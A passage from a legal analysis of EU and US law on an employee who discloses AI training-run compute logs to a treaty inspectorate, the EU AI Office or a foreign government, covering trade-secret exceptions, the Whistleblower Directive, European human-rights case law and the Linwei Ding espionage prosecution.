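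The employee has good reasons to send more than the minimum. The company could accuse an employee who sends only an extract of selecting misleading entries, and inspectors could more easily detect tampering in a complete log. The employee could compromise by sending an extract and leaving the full log intact with a lawyer in case the inspectorate asks for it. The employee would still have to justify keeping a copy, but could point to a specific need for it.

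Disclosing AI training records could do more than commercial harm. Sandeen and Mylly accept that confidentiality may be in the public interest in some cases. Detailed training methods could help other developers build the kind of model that the treaty was meant to restrict. A company could therefore argue, with some justification, that an employee who released the full run configuration had endangered the public they claimed to protect. Releasing the utilisation figure and the dates would create almost no such risk.

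### When the recipient is a rival state

If the employee sent the same extract to the government of a rival state instead of the inspectorate, the text of ground (b) would still not exclude the recipient, but a judge would probably examine the employee's purpose much more closely. Recital 4 lists economic espionage among the practices that led the EU to legislate, and the company would describe the report as economic espionage.

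The employee's best argument would be that the rival state had a reason to act when nobody else did, because it had limited its own companies. It may have been the only party willing to demand an inspection. If the treaty let each party request an inspection, reporting to the rival state would fit the system the parties had agreed to.

This answer could be hard to believe if an inspectorate had been available and willing to take reports, or if the employee had accepted money or a job from the recipient. A judge would also want to know whether the employee had asked for confidentiality, and whether the files went to an arms-control office or an intelligence service. An offer of asylum should count for much less than a payment, because someone reporting a powerful company or government may legitimately need protection.

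A judge should not infer a bad motive from the recipient's nationality alone. EU lawmakers have been debating a similar point in the Data Act, which requires companies to share data in certain circumstances. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes a draft amendment from June 2026 under which a company could not withhold trade secrets because of "generalised assumptions" about a foreign country. It would have to identify a specific risk that safeguards could not address. A judge could sensibly require the same kind of evidence from a company that alleges espionage, although the draft does not concern Article 5.

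If ground (b) failed, the court would still have some discretion over remedies. Under Recital 21, judges should consider the seriousness of the conduct and the interests of third parties. The company might obtain an order against further disclosures but only modest damages. Under Recital 22, judges should also be able to act against a company that brings a manifestly unfounded case to intimidate or harass the person it sues. An employee who sent a careful extract to an inspectorate could request such measures more credibly than one who approached a rival state.

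### Freedom of expression and other legitimate interests

Ground (a) may help an employee who cannot show misconduct. It protects the exercise of the Charter right to freedom of expression and information, which includes imparting information "regardless of frontiers". Sandeen and Mylly stress that it is unusual for an exception to refer directly to a fundamental right without adding conditions of its own. An employee who warned a foreign health agency about the biological-weapon tests could rely on ground (a) without accusing the company of wrongdoing.

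Keeping information confidential is one of the recognised reasons for restricting this right. A judge applying ground (a) would have to decide whether punishing the employee was necessary in a democratic society, using the human-rights case law on whistleblowers. So a court may apply conditions even though the Directive sets none. According to Dubey, the outcome depends on weighing the interests in each case, which makes ground (a) flexible but hard to predict.

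The scope of ground (d) depends on what it means for the law to "recognise" a legitimate interest. The ground seems best read as protecting interests that the law accepts as legitimate, even where no rule specifically permits the disclosure. Sandeen and Mylly describe it more narrowly, as covering circumstances in which specific EU or national rules allow disclosure. But Article 3(2) already makes a disclosure lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it, so ground (d) would add nothing if it covered only those disclosures.

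France's highest court for commercial cases, the Court of Cassation, took the broader approach in June 2024. An appeal court had held Speed Rabbit Pizza liable for breaching a trade secret because it used an internal Domino's document as evidence in a lawsuit accusing Domino's of unfair competition. The Court of Cassation overturned that part of the ruling. It held that a litigant's right to prove its case could be a legitimate interest under the French version of ground (d), and that the appeal court should have considered whether the document was indispensable to proving the case and whether the harm to secrecy was strictly proportionate to that aim.

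The same reasoning could apply to a treaty. If the EU concluded the treaty, EU law would make it binding on the member states, and the employee could argue that EU law therefore recognised an interest in verifying compliance. A treaty that only Ireland had joined would probably need support in Irish legislation. In either case, the employee would probably have to meet the test from the pizza case, which requires that the inspectorate needed the records and that the employee sent no more than it needed.

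### What member states may change

Member states may give companies more protection than the Directive requires, but they must still comply with the provisions listed in Article 1(1). Article 5 is one of these, so countries cannot weaken the security it offers by adding conditions of their own.

A member state therefore cannot restrict ground (b) to reports made to its own authorities, or require employees to complain internally first. Sandeen and Mylly argue that states have no discretion over Article 5, despite its open wording. States may have a little more room than that to extend protection, because ground (d) covers interests recognised by national law. A state could, for example, pass a law recognising an interest in reporting to a treaty inspectorate.

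Article 1(1) is easier to enforce against a government than against a company. Directives bind states, so an employee in a dispute with a private company cannot rely on Article 5 to override a national statute that plainly contradicts it. The judge must interpret the statute in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows. If the wording does not allow it, the employee might be able to claim compensation from the state, but only after losing to the company.

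### Germany and France

Germany enacted its version about ten months late, largely because of disagreement over whistleblowers, employees and journalists, according to Dubey. The German exception is § 5 of the Trade Secrets Act, and the French one is Article L151-8 of the Commercial Code, part of a July 2018 law. Neither exception limits who may receive a report of wrongdoing.

| | Directive, Article 5(b) | Germany, § 5 | France, Article L151-8 |
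|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | The court dismisses the application | The conduct is not prohibited | The company cannot assert the secret against the person |
| What the person reveals | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | An unlawful act, or professional or other misconduct | Illegal activity, wrongdoing or reprehensible behaviour |
| Public-interest test | The person acted for the purpose of protecting it | The conduct was suitable for protecting it | The person acted to protect it, and in good faith |
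| Relation to other grounds | One of four | An example within a general exception for legitimate interests | One of several separate exceptions |

The German government's bill originally required that a person intend to protect the public interest. Parliament instead required that the acquisition, use or disclosure be "suitable" for protecting it, which is close to what Xnet wanted. An employee in a German court should therefore not have to prove their intentions, and a company would gain little by showing that the employee disliked their manager.

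The change may also conflict with the Directive. If a spiteful employee makes a disclosure that is "suitable" under German law, the company loses a remedy that the Directive appears to give it. A German judge might avoid this conflict by reading the purpose test back into § 5. The opposite conflict could arise if a well-meaning employee sent records to a recipient who could do nothing useful with them. The disclosure would satisfy the Directive's purpose test but might not be "suitable", and the employee could then argue that Germany had narrowed the exception.

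The German test does not make it much easier to report to a rival state either. The parties would argue about the likely effect of the report instead of the employee's motive. The employee would have to show that the rival government could use the logs to have the breach investigated, and the company would reply that the government was more likely to use them to improve its own models.

France's version of the exception adds the words "in good faith", which Article 5 does not contain. Recital 20 mentions good faith only as a reason to excuse people who fall short of the criteria. A French court could avoid a conflict with the Directive by reading the phrase as a description of the public-interest purpose. If it instead rejected a true and useful report because the employee also wanted revenge, the employee would have a good argument under Article 1(1) that the ruling conflicts with the Directive.

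### The missing rulings and the late evaluation

The EU's Court of Justice could settle most of these questions, but it does not appear to have interpreted ground (b) yet. When Sandeen and Mylly wrote in 2020, there was no case law on the exception. *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence*, by Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans, lists the Court's whistleblowing cases up to November 2025, and none concerns Article 5. Most are actions against governments that were late in transposing the Whistleblower Directive. The trade-secret rulings that Dubey reviews concern other matters, such as public procurement and access to documents held by the EU's medicines agency.

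Dubey also discusses *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 ruling on automated credit checks that offers a hint of the Court's approach. A woman wanted to know how a company had assessed her creditworthiness, and the company objected that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that in such a case the company must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The judges evidently accepted confidential disclosure to an official body with a legal duty to decide the matter. This helps an employee who reports to an inspectorate with a similar role, though the ruling rested on data-protection law and the official bodies were European.

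National courts may have decided relevant cases without attracting much notice. Dubey complains that member states do not publish trade-secret judgments systematically, and that the EU's study of trade-secret litigation could not identify the claimant in half the cases it examined. A lawyer advising the employee would need to search the relevant country's court decisions.

The Directive's last chapter, *Sanctions, reporting and final provisions*, required the Commission to produce an intermediate report by 9 June 2022, covering the effects on freedom of expression among other things, and a full evaluation by 9 June 2026. The Commission ordered a study to support the intermediate report in June 2024, two years after that report was due, according to *Tanulmány az üzleti titok irányelv alkalmazásáról*, a notice from Hungary's intellectual property office (SZTNH). The researchers were still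 collecting questionnaire responses that autumn. The Commission does not appear to have published the full evaluation by early December 2026.

When it does, changes to Article 5 may not be high on the agenda. Dubey's five recommendations for the evaluation include clearer rules on which country's law applies and better protection of secrets during lawsuits, but none concerns whistleblowing. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria are pressing for stronger protection of trade secrets in talks on simplifying the Data Act and the EU's data-protection rules. Campaigners who want Article 5 to mention treaty bodies by name therefore face a risk, because reopening the article would also give those governments a chance to restrict it.

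## European reporting channels and the right to free expression

An employee who reports through an official EU channel may not need Article 5. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, makes some disclosures of trade secrets lawful from the start. It protects employees more fully than Article 5, but only if they report through the right channel.

### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

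Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive applies to people who learn through their work of a breach of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety, public health and network security. If their report contains trade secrets and meets that Directive's conditions, it counts as lawful under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive, which covers disclosures that EU or national law allows, so the company has no claim for misappropriation.

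The employee's motives do not matter, whereas Article 5(b) requires a public-interest purpose. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information when they reported it. Recital 97 also requires the company to prove that the employee did not meet the conditions, while American courts require the employee to prove that they did.

The protection extends beyond trade-secret claims. Article 21(2) removes liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a company cannot use a contract to remove that protection. The employee is also not liable for how they obtained the records, unless they committed a separate crime in doing so. For example, the European Union says an employee would not be liable for reading a co-worker's emails or opening files they do not normally use. Hacking remains a matter for national criminal law.

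The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, and recital 91 excludes "superfluous information" sent without such grounds. As under Article 5, the records of crashes and abandoned settings would probably be unprotected.

The other main condition is that the breach must be of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, so exceeding a treaty's cap on training runs would not qualify by itself. The EU would first have to put the cap into legislation that the Directive covers, or a member state would have to extend its own whistleblower law. If the EU did legislate, the Directive could also cover a company that split one large run into two on paper to stay below the cap, because its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without formally breaking it.

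Article 16(4) protects the company in return. Authorities that receive trade secrets may not use or disclose them beyond what is necessary for "proper follow-up", which means checking the report and dealing with the breach. This resembles Menell's idea of a trusted intermediary. An authority could show the compute logs to an engineer helping it check the total, but could not pass them to a national AI company that wanted to train models more cheaply. Whether follow-up could include sending the logs abroad is a separate question.

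### Where a report may go

Article 6 protects only people who use one of the Directive's channels.

| Channel | Who receives the report | When the employee may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The employer, or a third party that runs the channel for it | At any time |
| Competent authority | A national authority that a member state has designated | At any time, without reporting internally first |
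| EU institutions | An institution, body, office or agency of the EU | On the same terms as a competent authority |
| Public disclosure | The public | After official reports have failed, or in certain urgent or hopeless cases |

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The Directive allows third parties to run these channels, so a company could in theory appoint a treaty inspectorate. But the inspectorate would then receive reports on the company's behalf, and a company hiding a breach is unlikely to appoint it.

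A competent authority must be a "national authority" designated under the Directive. The US Department of Commerce and the Chinese foreign ministry are national authorities, but no member state has designated them under its whistleblower law. A treaty inspectorate is not a national authority. The definition is more favorable to an employee in Dublin who writes to a designated authority in France, because it covers "any" designated authority, not just those in the employee's own country. If the French authority lacked the power to deal with the breach, it would have to pass the report to an authority that had it.

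An inspectorate also falls outside the third channel. Even if the EU joined the treaty, paid part of the inspectorate's budget and provided its headquarters, the inspectorate would belong to the treaty's members, not to the EU.

### Public disclosure as the nearest fit

Public disclosure is the Whistleblower Directive channel that comes closest to covering reports to foreign governments or treaty bodies, because the Directive does not limit it to named recipients. Article 5(6) defines it as making information "available in the public domain". Recital 45 gives a wide range of examples, including disclosures to elected officials, civil society organisations and trade unions. An employee could argue that if telling one member of parliament counts, telling an inspectorate should too.

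A serious weakness in the argument is that an employee who asks the inspectorate to keep the logs confidential is trying to keep them out of the public domain. The recital's examples make more sense as people likely to publicize the information, whereas an inspectorate bound to secrecy must keep it from the public. A foreign member of parliament would fit the examples better than a foreign ministry, although an employee could not be sure that a private briefing was enough.

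Even if the inspectorate counted, the employee would have to meet the conditions for going public. One way is to report to an authority first and wait. If the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases, the employee may make a public disclosure. The employee may also do so immediately with reasonable grounds to believe any of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it could cause irreversible damage.
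- Reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation.
- The authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because they are colluding with the company or because someone may destroy the evidence.

An employee who believed that the government was helping the company evade the cap might well meet the last of these. The Directive could then protect them for publishing an extract from the logs but not for confidentially sending the same extract to Geneva, an odd result that Article 5(b) avoids.

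A judge might reason that anyone entitled to tell the public may also tell one inspectorate. That would be sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 6, which requires a person to have used one of the channels. An employee who meets the conditions for public disclosure could instead publish a short extract and point the inspectorate to it. The Directive would probably protect the publication, but not a later private delivery of the full logs.

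### National security and classified records

Using the correct channel may not protect a whistleblower if the records concern national security. Article 3(2) leaves member states responsible for their own security and free to protect their "essential security interests". Article 3(3) leaves the rules on classified information in place, and the release from liability in Article 21(2) is expressly subject to both provisions.

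Recital 25 refers to classified information as information that EU law, or the law of the member state concerned, protects for security reasons. Ordinary training records therefore do not become classified merely because governments consider AI strategically important, and a company's own "confidential" stamp does not affect the Directive's protection. An American classification would matter only if EU or national law also protected the information, as it might under an agreement on sharing secrets.

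Suppose part of the cluster had trained a model for a member state's defence ministry, and the ministry had classified the job names. An employee who sent those names even to a designated authority could be prosecuted under secrecy law. Leaving the names out would avoid that risk but weaken the proof that there was a single run. A lawyer would need to find out whether the country had a separate procedure for reporting classified matters.

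Article 3(2)'s wording on essential security interests is broader than the rule on classified information, and a government might cite it to stop unclassified compute records from going abroad. The government would still need a national rule to enforce, because Article 3(2) preserves a state's power to protect its security but does not itself prohibit anything.

### Reports under the AI Act

Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes how the Commission launched a tool at the end of November 2025 for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. The tool is run by the AI Office, the Commission's centre of expertise on AI governance. The Commission warned at the time that people who broke non-disclosure agreements to use it had no legal protection against retaliation. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission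 said the Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026. Until then, users had to rely on encryption and anonymity, and Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that this gap in legal protection left them exposed to retaliation.

Since August, an employee who reports a breach of the AI Act should therefore have the protection of Article 21(7). The Directive works mainly through national legislation, so a lawyer should still check how the relevant country's whistleblower law covers AI Act reports.

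The change could help the employee in the invented case if the company put the same false total in both its AI Act documents and its treaty declaration. The employee could then report a suspected breach of the AI Act and use the logs as evidence.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports about providers of general-purpose AI models and about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It is open to people with a professional connection to these providers, a group that Pingen explains includes contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Members of the public have a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires their names and contact details.

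Anonymity may not last if only a dozen people at the company can open the logs. If the company later identifies an anonymous reporter, that person can still claim the Directive's protection if they met its conditions.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a report to it goes to an EU institution under Article 6(4), although an engineer in San Francisco may see the office as a foreign or international inspectorate. Article 6(4) would not cover a report to a treaty inspectorate, even one that employed the same kind of experts and investigated the same training run, because its authority would come from an agreement between states.

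The US immunity almost certainly does not cover a report to the AI Office, because the Office's staff are not American officials. An American citizen working in Dublin could report through the Commission's tool as intended and have a complete defence to a trade-secret claim under Irish law, but still face a claim under the US statute.

### Whether the channels narrow Article 5(b)

An employee who bypasses these channels and writes to a treaty inspectorate loses the protection of the Whistleblower Directive. It is less clear whether they also lose the protection of Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive, which does not specify who may receive a disclosure.

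Both sides could cite Recital 98 of the Whistleblower Directive. The company would first point to its statement that the Trade Secrets Directive's exemptions "should remain applicable for all disclosures of trade secrets falling outside the scope" of the Whistleblower Directive. This could imply that the exemptions no longer apply to disclosures within that scope. The law firm Oppenhoff (2021) similarly wrote that the Whistleblower Directive now provides a narrower framework for a matter that the Trade Secrets Directive had largely left to member states.

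One practical argument for this reading is that employees would have less reason to use the EU's reporting system if they could send the same records to any government and still defeat a trade-secret claim. Under that system, authorities must protect the secrets they receive, acknowledge reports within seven days and tell the employee what action they have taken.

The employee would point out that recital 98 also calls the two laws "complementary". Under the recital, people who disclose trade secrets "should only benefit from the protection granted by this Directive" if they meet its conditions. "This Directive" means the Whistleblower Directive, so failing its conditions need not affect a defence under another law. Sandeen and Mylly also think Article 5 should keep its full breadth.

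The articles support the employee more strongly than the recital does. Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive makes qualifying reports lawful through Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive and leaves the text of Article 5 unchanged. Under Article 25(2), implementing the Whistleblower Directive must not be grounds for reducing protection that member states already gave. France and Germany had enacted their versions of Article 5(b) before the EU adopted the Whistleblower Directive in October 2019. Reading the new channels into those exceptions as a requirement would take away protection that employees in both countries already had.

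The narrow reading would also give employees less protection for exposing more serious conduct. An employee who told an inspectorate about a breach of EU safety law could not use Article 5(b), even though one who reported lawful but disgraceful behaviour could. The EU is unlikely to have intended this, so the reading that preserves Article 5(b) is better.

Until a court confirms that, the extension to the AI Act creates a small risk for employees who report abroad. Before August 2026, a report about the AI Act usually fell outside the Whistleblower Directive, so recital 98 clearly left Article 5(b) available. A company can now argue that the same report falls within the Directive's scope and must follow its channels. The employee might reply that a report to Geneva is outside the scope because the Directive provides no channel to Geneva, but the Directive defines its scope by the kinds of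 breach and the people it covers, not by who receives the report. It would be safer for the employee to focus a report to an inspectorate on the treaty breach and the false declaration, and to send any complaint about the AI Act to the AI Office.

The EU could remove the doubt by amending the Whistleblower Directive, which the Commission is evaluating. Article 27 required a report on the Directive's impact by 17 December 2025, but the public consultation did not open until 28 January 2026 and closed on 22 April. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, Nowers and Terracol (2026) warned that businesses might use the evaluation to seek weaker rules, such as requiring internal channels only in companies with 250 or more workers. They would prefer the Commission to enforce the existing Directive. In July 2024 the Commission found that some countries restricted direct reports to authorities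 or made protection depend on the whistleblower's motive.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, visited five countries to assess the Directive. Many of the people it consulted thought the Directive's scope was too narrow. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* adds that limiting protection to specific areas of EU law may create uncertainty and discourage reports. The Commission's evaluation must also consider how member states cooperate on cross-border breaches, which gives campaigners a chance to raise the position of treaty bodies.

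### *Guja*, *Halet* and the right to free expression

An employee whom neither directive protects may still rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees freedom of expression. The Convention binds all EU member states and several other countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It applies mainly to governments and courts, but a state may also have to protect free expression against a private employer. Judges can therefore use it when deciding a company's lawsuit, and it informs the free-expression exception in Article 5(a) of the Trade Secrets Directive.

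The European Court of Human Rights set out its test for whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's prosecution service, gave a newspaper two letters, one of which suggested that a senior politician had pressured prosecutors over a case against police officers. The service dismissed him, and the Court found that this violated Article 10.

The 17-judge Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights refined the test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. A former colleague had already copied thousands of pages showing how PwC obtained favourable tax rulings for multinational companies, and the material had reached a television journalist. Halet contacted the same journalist in May 2012 and later handed over 16 documents, 14 of them clients' tax returns. An association of journalists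 published them in November 2014 as part of the "Luxleaks" affair.

PwC dismissed Halet. It limited its compensation claim to one euro but obtained permission to register a €10 million mortgage on his property. The first court convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy, and gave him a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. The appeal court removed the prison sentence but kept the fine. It accepted that he had acted in good faith, but thought the tax returns added too little to the public debate to justify the harm to PwC.

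The Grand Chamber disagreed by twelve votes to five. It applied the six criteria from *Guja* as follows:

| Criterion | What the Court found in *Halet* |
|---|---|
| Were other channels available? | Going to the media was acceptable, because PwC's tax work was lawful and part of its normal business |
| Was the information in the public interest? | Yes, even though a public debate had already begun |
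| Was it authentic? | Yes, and nobody disputed this |
| What harm did the disclosure cause? | Some harm to PwC and its clients, and to the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy |
| Did the employee act in good faith? | Yes, he sought neither profit nor harm to PwC |
| How severe was the penalty? | Disproportionate, because a criminal conviction on top of dismissal could deter others |

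The Court concluded that the public interest outweighed all the harm and that Halet's conviction violated his right to free expression, even though the fine was small. It ordered Luxembourg to pay him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 towards his costs.

Some of the Court's reasoning applies well to disclosures abroad. It held that information may be of public interest to "other States and their citizens", and it took into account the countries losing tax revenue because of Luxembourg's practices. A company's breach of an international cap on AI training would similarly affect people in many countries.

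The Court also gave the most weight to disclosures of unlawful conduct, less to disclosures of lawful but reprehensible conduct, and the least to disclosures that only provoke debate about whether the public is being harmed. Four of the dissenting judges objected that almost anything could fall into this last group, so employees and prosecutors could not predict the outcome. The objection matters more to an employee who reports a dangerous but lawful model than to one who can prove a false declaration.

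An employee is unlikely to get quick relief from the Strasbourg court. Halet handed over the documents in late 2012 and did not win until February 2023. The judgment is more useful to a lawyer arguing before a national judge at the start of a case.

### Applying the channel and harm tests to the compute logs

Halet had no reason to alert his managers to lawful work they had assigned him. The employee in the hypothetical case is reporting something the company should not be doing, so a judge would ask why the employee did not first tell a manager or the compliance department.

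The Court accepts direct reports to outsiders if internal channels are unreliable or the employee is likely to face retaliation. Whistleblowers may meet this test if senior managers had approved the false declaration, because an internal complaint could give those managers time to alter the logs.

Bypassing public authorities would be harder to justify. If the AI Office could investigate the same false figure, the company would argue that the employee had an effective and discreet alternative in Europe. The employee would need to show that the AI Office could not deal with the treaty breach or had failed to act. An inspectorate has an advantage over the media because the Court expects employees to go first to a superior or another "competent authority or body", and does not specify that the body must be national. An inspectorate with a mandate to check training runs could reasonably claim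 to be competent, but a rival state's intelligence service could not. The Court also treats the choice of recipient as evidence of whether the employee acted in good faith.

On harm, the employee should first argue that the commercial damage is limited, because competitors would not see the extract if the inspectorate kept it secret. The Court found no proof of lasting damage to PwC, noting that its turnover increased after a difficult year following Luxleaks. An AI company would need evidence of harm beyond embarrassment and the cost of answering an inspector's questions.

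The company can rely on a different part of *Halet*, which now requires judges to consider every harmful effect of a disclosure, including effects on third parties and the public. The logs might reveal a chip supplier's secrets or the work of other customers who share the data centre. Judges would also consider the danger that the run configuration could help other developers build a restricted model. Sending the short extract to the inspectorate would avoid most of this harm. All of it would be more likely if a rival government received the complete logs.

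## Liability that neither exception removes

An employee who defeats a trade-secret claim in Europe may still face charges in the United States. A direct report to a foreign government or treaty body almost certainly falls outside the US immunity, so the federal trade-secret crimes apply to it, subject to the territorial rule in § 1837. The company can also bring claims under contract, property and computer law, and most of these remain available even when an exception covers the disclosure.

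### Economic espionage

To convict someone of economic espionage under § 1831 of the U.S. Code, prosecutors must prove three things:

1. The information was a trade secret.
2. The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received it without authorisation, or attempted or conspired to do so.
3. The defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a "foreign agent".

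The maximum penalty for an individual is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) adds that the fine can rise to twice the gain or loss from the offence, and that the court must order the defendant to compensate the victim.

The second element is easy to satisfy. The statute's list of acts includes both downloading the logs and emailing them, and an employee whose email never arrived could still be guilty of an attempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawyers disagree over whether a defendant must know that the information is a trade secret or only that it is proprietary. The Department of Justice maintains that a defendant need not know the statutory definition. An employee who sincerely believed that evidence of a treaty breach could never be a trade secret would therefore have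 an uncertain defence.

The third element distinguishes a report abroad from an ordinary leak. An archived guide for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, cites a 1996 House report under which a benefit need not be economic and can be "reputational, strategic, or tactical". Evidence of a treaty breach easily fits that description. A foreign ministry that received the compute logs would learn roughly how large a model its rival had trained, and could use the breach as leverage in negotiations. That would be a strategic benefit even if no foreign AI company saw the logs.

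Section 1831 has no exception for benefits to which a foreign government is entitled, and it does not require harm to the United States. Against this text, the employee could argue that the ministry gained only what the treaty had promised to every party, and that Congress cannot have meant to punish someone for helping to deliver it. The argument is reasonable if the United States has ratified the treaty and the treaty entitles its parties to such evidence.

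Good motives are not much help under § 1831 either, because knowing that a foreign government will benefit is enough, whereas Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive depends on the employee's purpose. An employee who wants only to protect the public may still know that the ministry will gain from the report. The guide describes the required state of mind as knowledge or "a firm belief", so an employee who merely saw some chance that a foreign government would benefit should not be guilty.

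### Whether a treaty body is a "foreign instrumentality"

Sending the logs to an inspectorate instead of a ministry makes the third element harder to prove. The test in § 1839 of the U.S. Code covers organisations that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages. In the legislative history in the guide, "substantially" means "material or significant, not technical or tenuous". The test is whether a foreign government directs the organisation's activities in practice, so owning most of a company's shares is not enough by itself, and owning only 10% does not rule the test out.

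An inspectorate that dozens of countries run jointly might fall outside the definition, which refers to "a foreign government" in the singular. Prosecutors could respond that singular words in federal law normally include the plural under the Dictionary Act, and that several foreign governments control the inspectorate together. That argument would be weak if the United States had a vote on the inspectorate's budget and leadership, but much stronger if the United States had never joined the treaty or had left it. A joint commission of the United States and China would be a difficult case because one foreign government would hold half the power.

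Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) points out that this definition is broader than the one in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which decides when American courts can hear cases against foreign states and their companies. That Act requires direct majority ownership by the state. A ruling that an entity is not an instrumentality for immunity purposes would therefore not settle its status under § 1831.

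Even if the inspectorate is not an instrumentality, the employee may know that its member governments will benefit from the disclosure. If the inspectorate circulates its evidence to every member, the logs will reach foreign ministries. Inspectors on loan from those ministries might also count as foreign agents, because they would still be employees of a foreign government. The employee would have a better defence if the inspectorate kept the logs to itself and told members only whether it had found a breach, although prosecutors might argue that this finding is also a benefit.

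### Theft of trade secrets

Section 1832, the ordinary crime of trade-secret theft, carries a lower maximum sentence but requires proof of an economic aim.

| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stand to benefit | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone except the owner, including the thief |
| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
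| State of mind about the benefit | Intent or knowledge | Intent to convert the secret to that benefit |
| Harm to the owner | Not required | The defendant must intend it or know it will happen |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Logs sent unpaid to a foreign ministry to expose a breach | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

The Congressional Research Service states that a defendant who intended no economic benefit does not violate § 1832. That should protect an employee who wanted only to expose the breach. The injury element would not protect the employee, because courts do not require malice. The employee need only have been practically certain that the company would suffer some disadvantage, and anyone who reports a company to an inspectorate expects that.

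An unpaid whistleblower's conduct fits the more serious crime, § 1831, better than the lesser one. Congress presumably wrote § 1831 with spies in mind and saw no need to consider how a foreign government would use a stolen secret, but the result is harsh for someone who hands over evidence of wrongdoing and asks for nothing in return.

Payment changes the analysis under § 1832 because the intended beneficiary can be the thief. Prosecutors could argue that an employee who sent the logs for a reward was converting them to personal profit. The employee could respond that the reward was for exposing a breach, not for the secret's commercial value. A court might accept that argument if the inspectorate paid a fixed sum for any confirmed report. It would be less likely to accept it if a ministry paid more for the full run configuration than for the four or five numbers that prove the breach.

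### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. From spring 2022 he copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The prosecution put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding was founding an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

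Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored the theft and he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria refused in June 2025. He held that § 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure and that "benefit" has a broad meaning, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports. But he warned that prosecutors would have to prove Ding intended or knew that the Chinese state would benefit, and that showing he hoped to help China as a country or enrich himself would not be enough.

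A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Chhabria acquitted him of all the espionage counts and upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage counts failed mainly because prosecutors could not show that Ding already had the state in mind when he took the files. The uploads ended in the spring of 2023, but most of the evidence about state bodies came from that autumn, when he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. Chhabria wrote that even this later evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", in the order quoted by MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

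On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

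The acquittal should not reassure a whistleblower. Prosecutors had to infer Ding's intentions towards the Chinese government from talks and applications that came months after the copying. An employee who emails compute logs to a foreign ministry creates direct evidence of the element missing in Ding's case. Having copied the logs earlier for an innocent reason would not help the employee, because the statute lists sending them as a separate act. The absence of a request from the ministry would not help either, because Chhabria's ruling of June 2025 requires no sponsorship. That ruling does not bind other judges, but it follows the wording of the statute closely.

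The employee would have a stronger defense to the theft counts than Ding, who wanted to build a business with what he took. Someone who sends an inspectorate a short extract, keeps no copy for a future employer and accepts no money has no comparable plan.

A written record of the employee's reasons would help them under Article 5, but in an American prosecution it might prove that they knew a foreign government would benefit. It would be sensible for the employee to write the record as a confidential communication to their lawyer, who could then decide whether to produce it.

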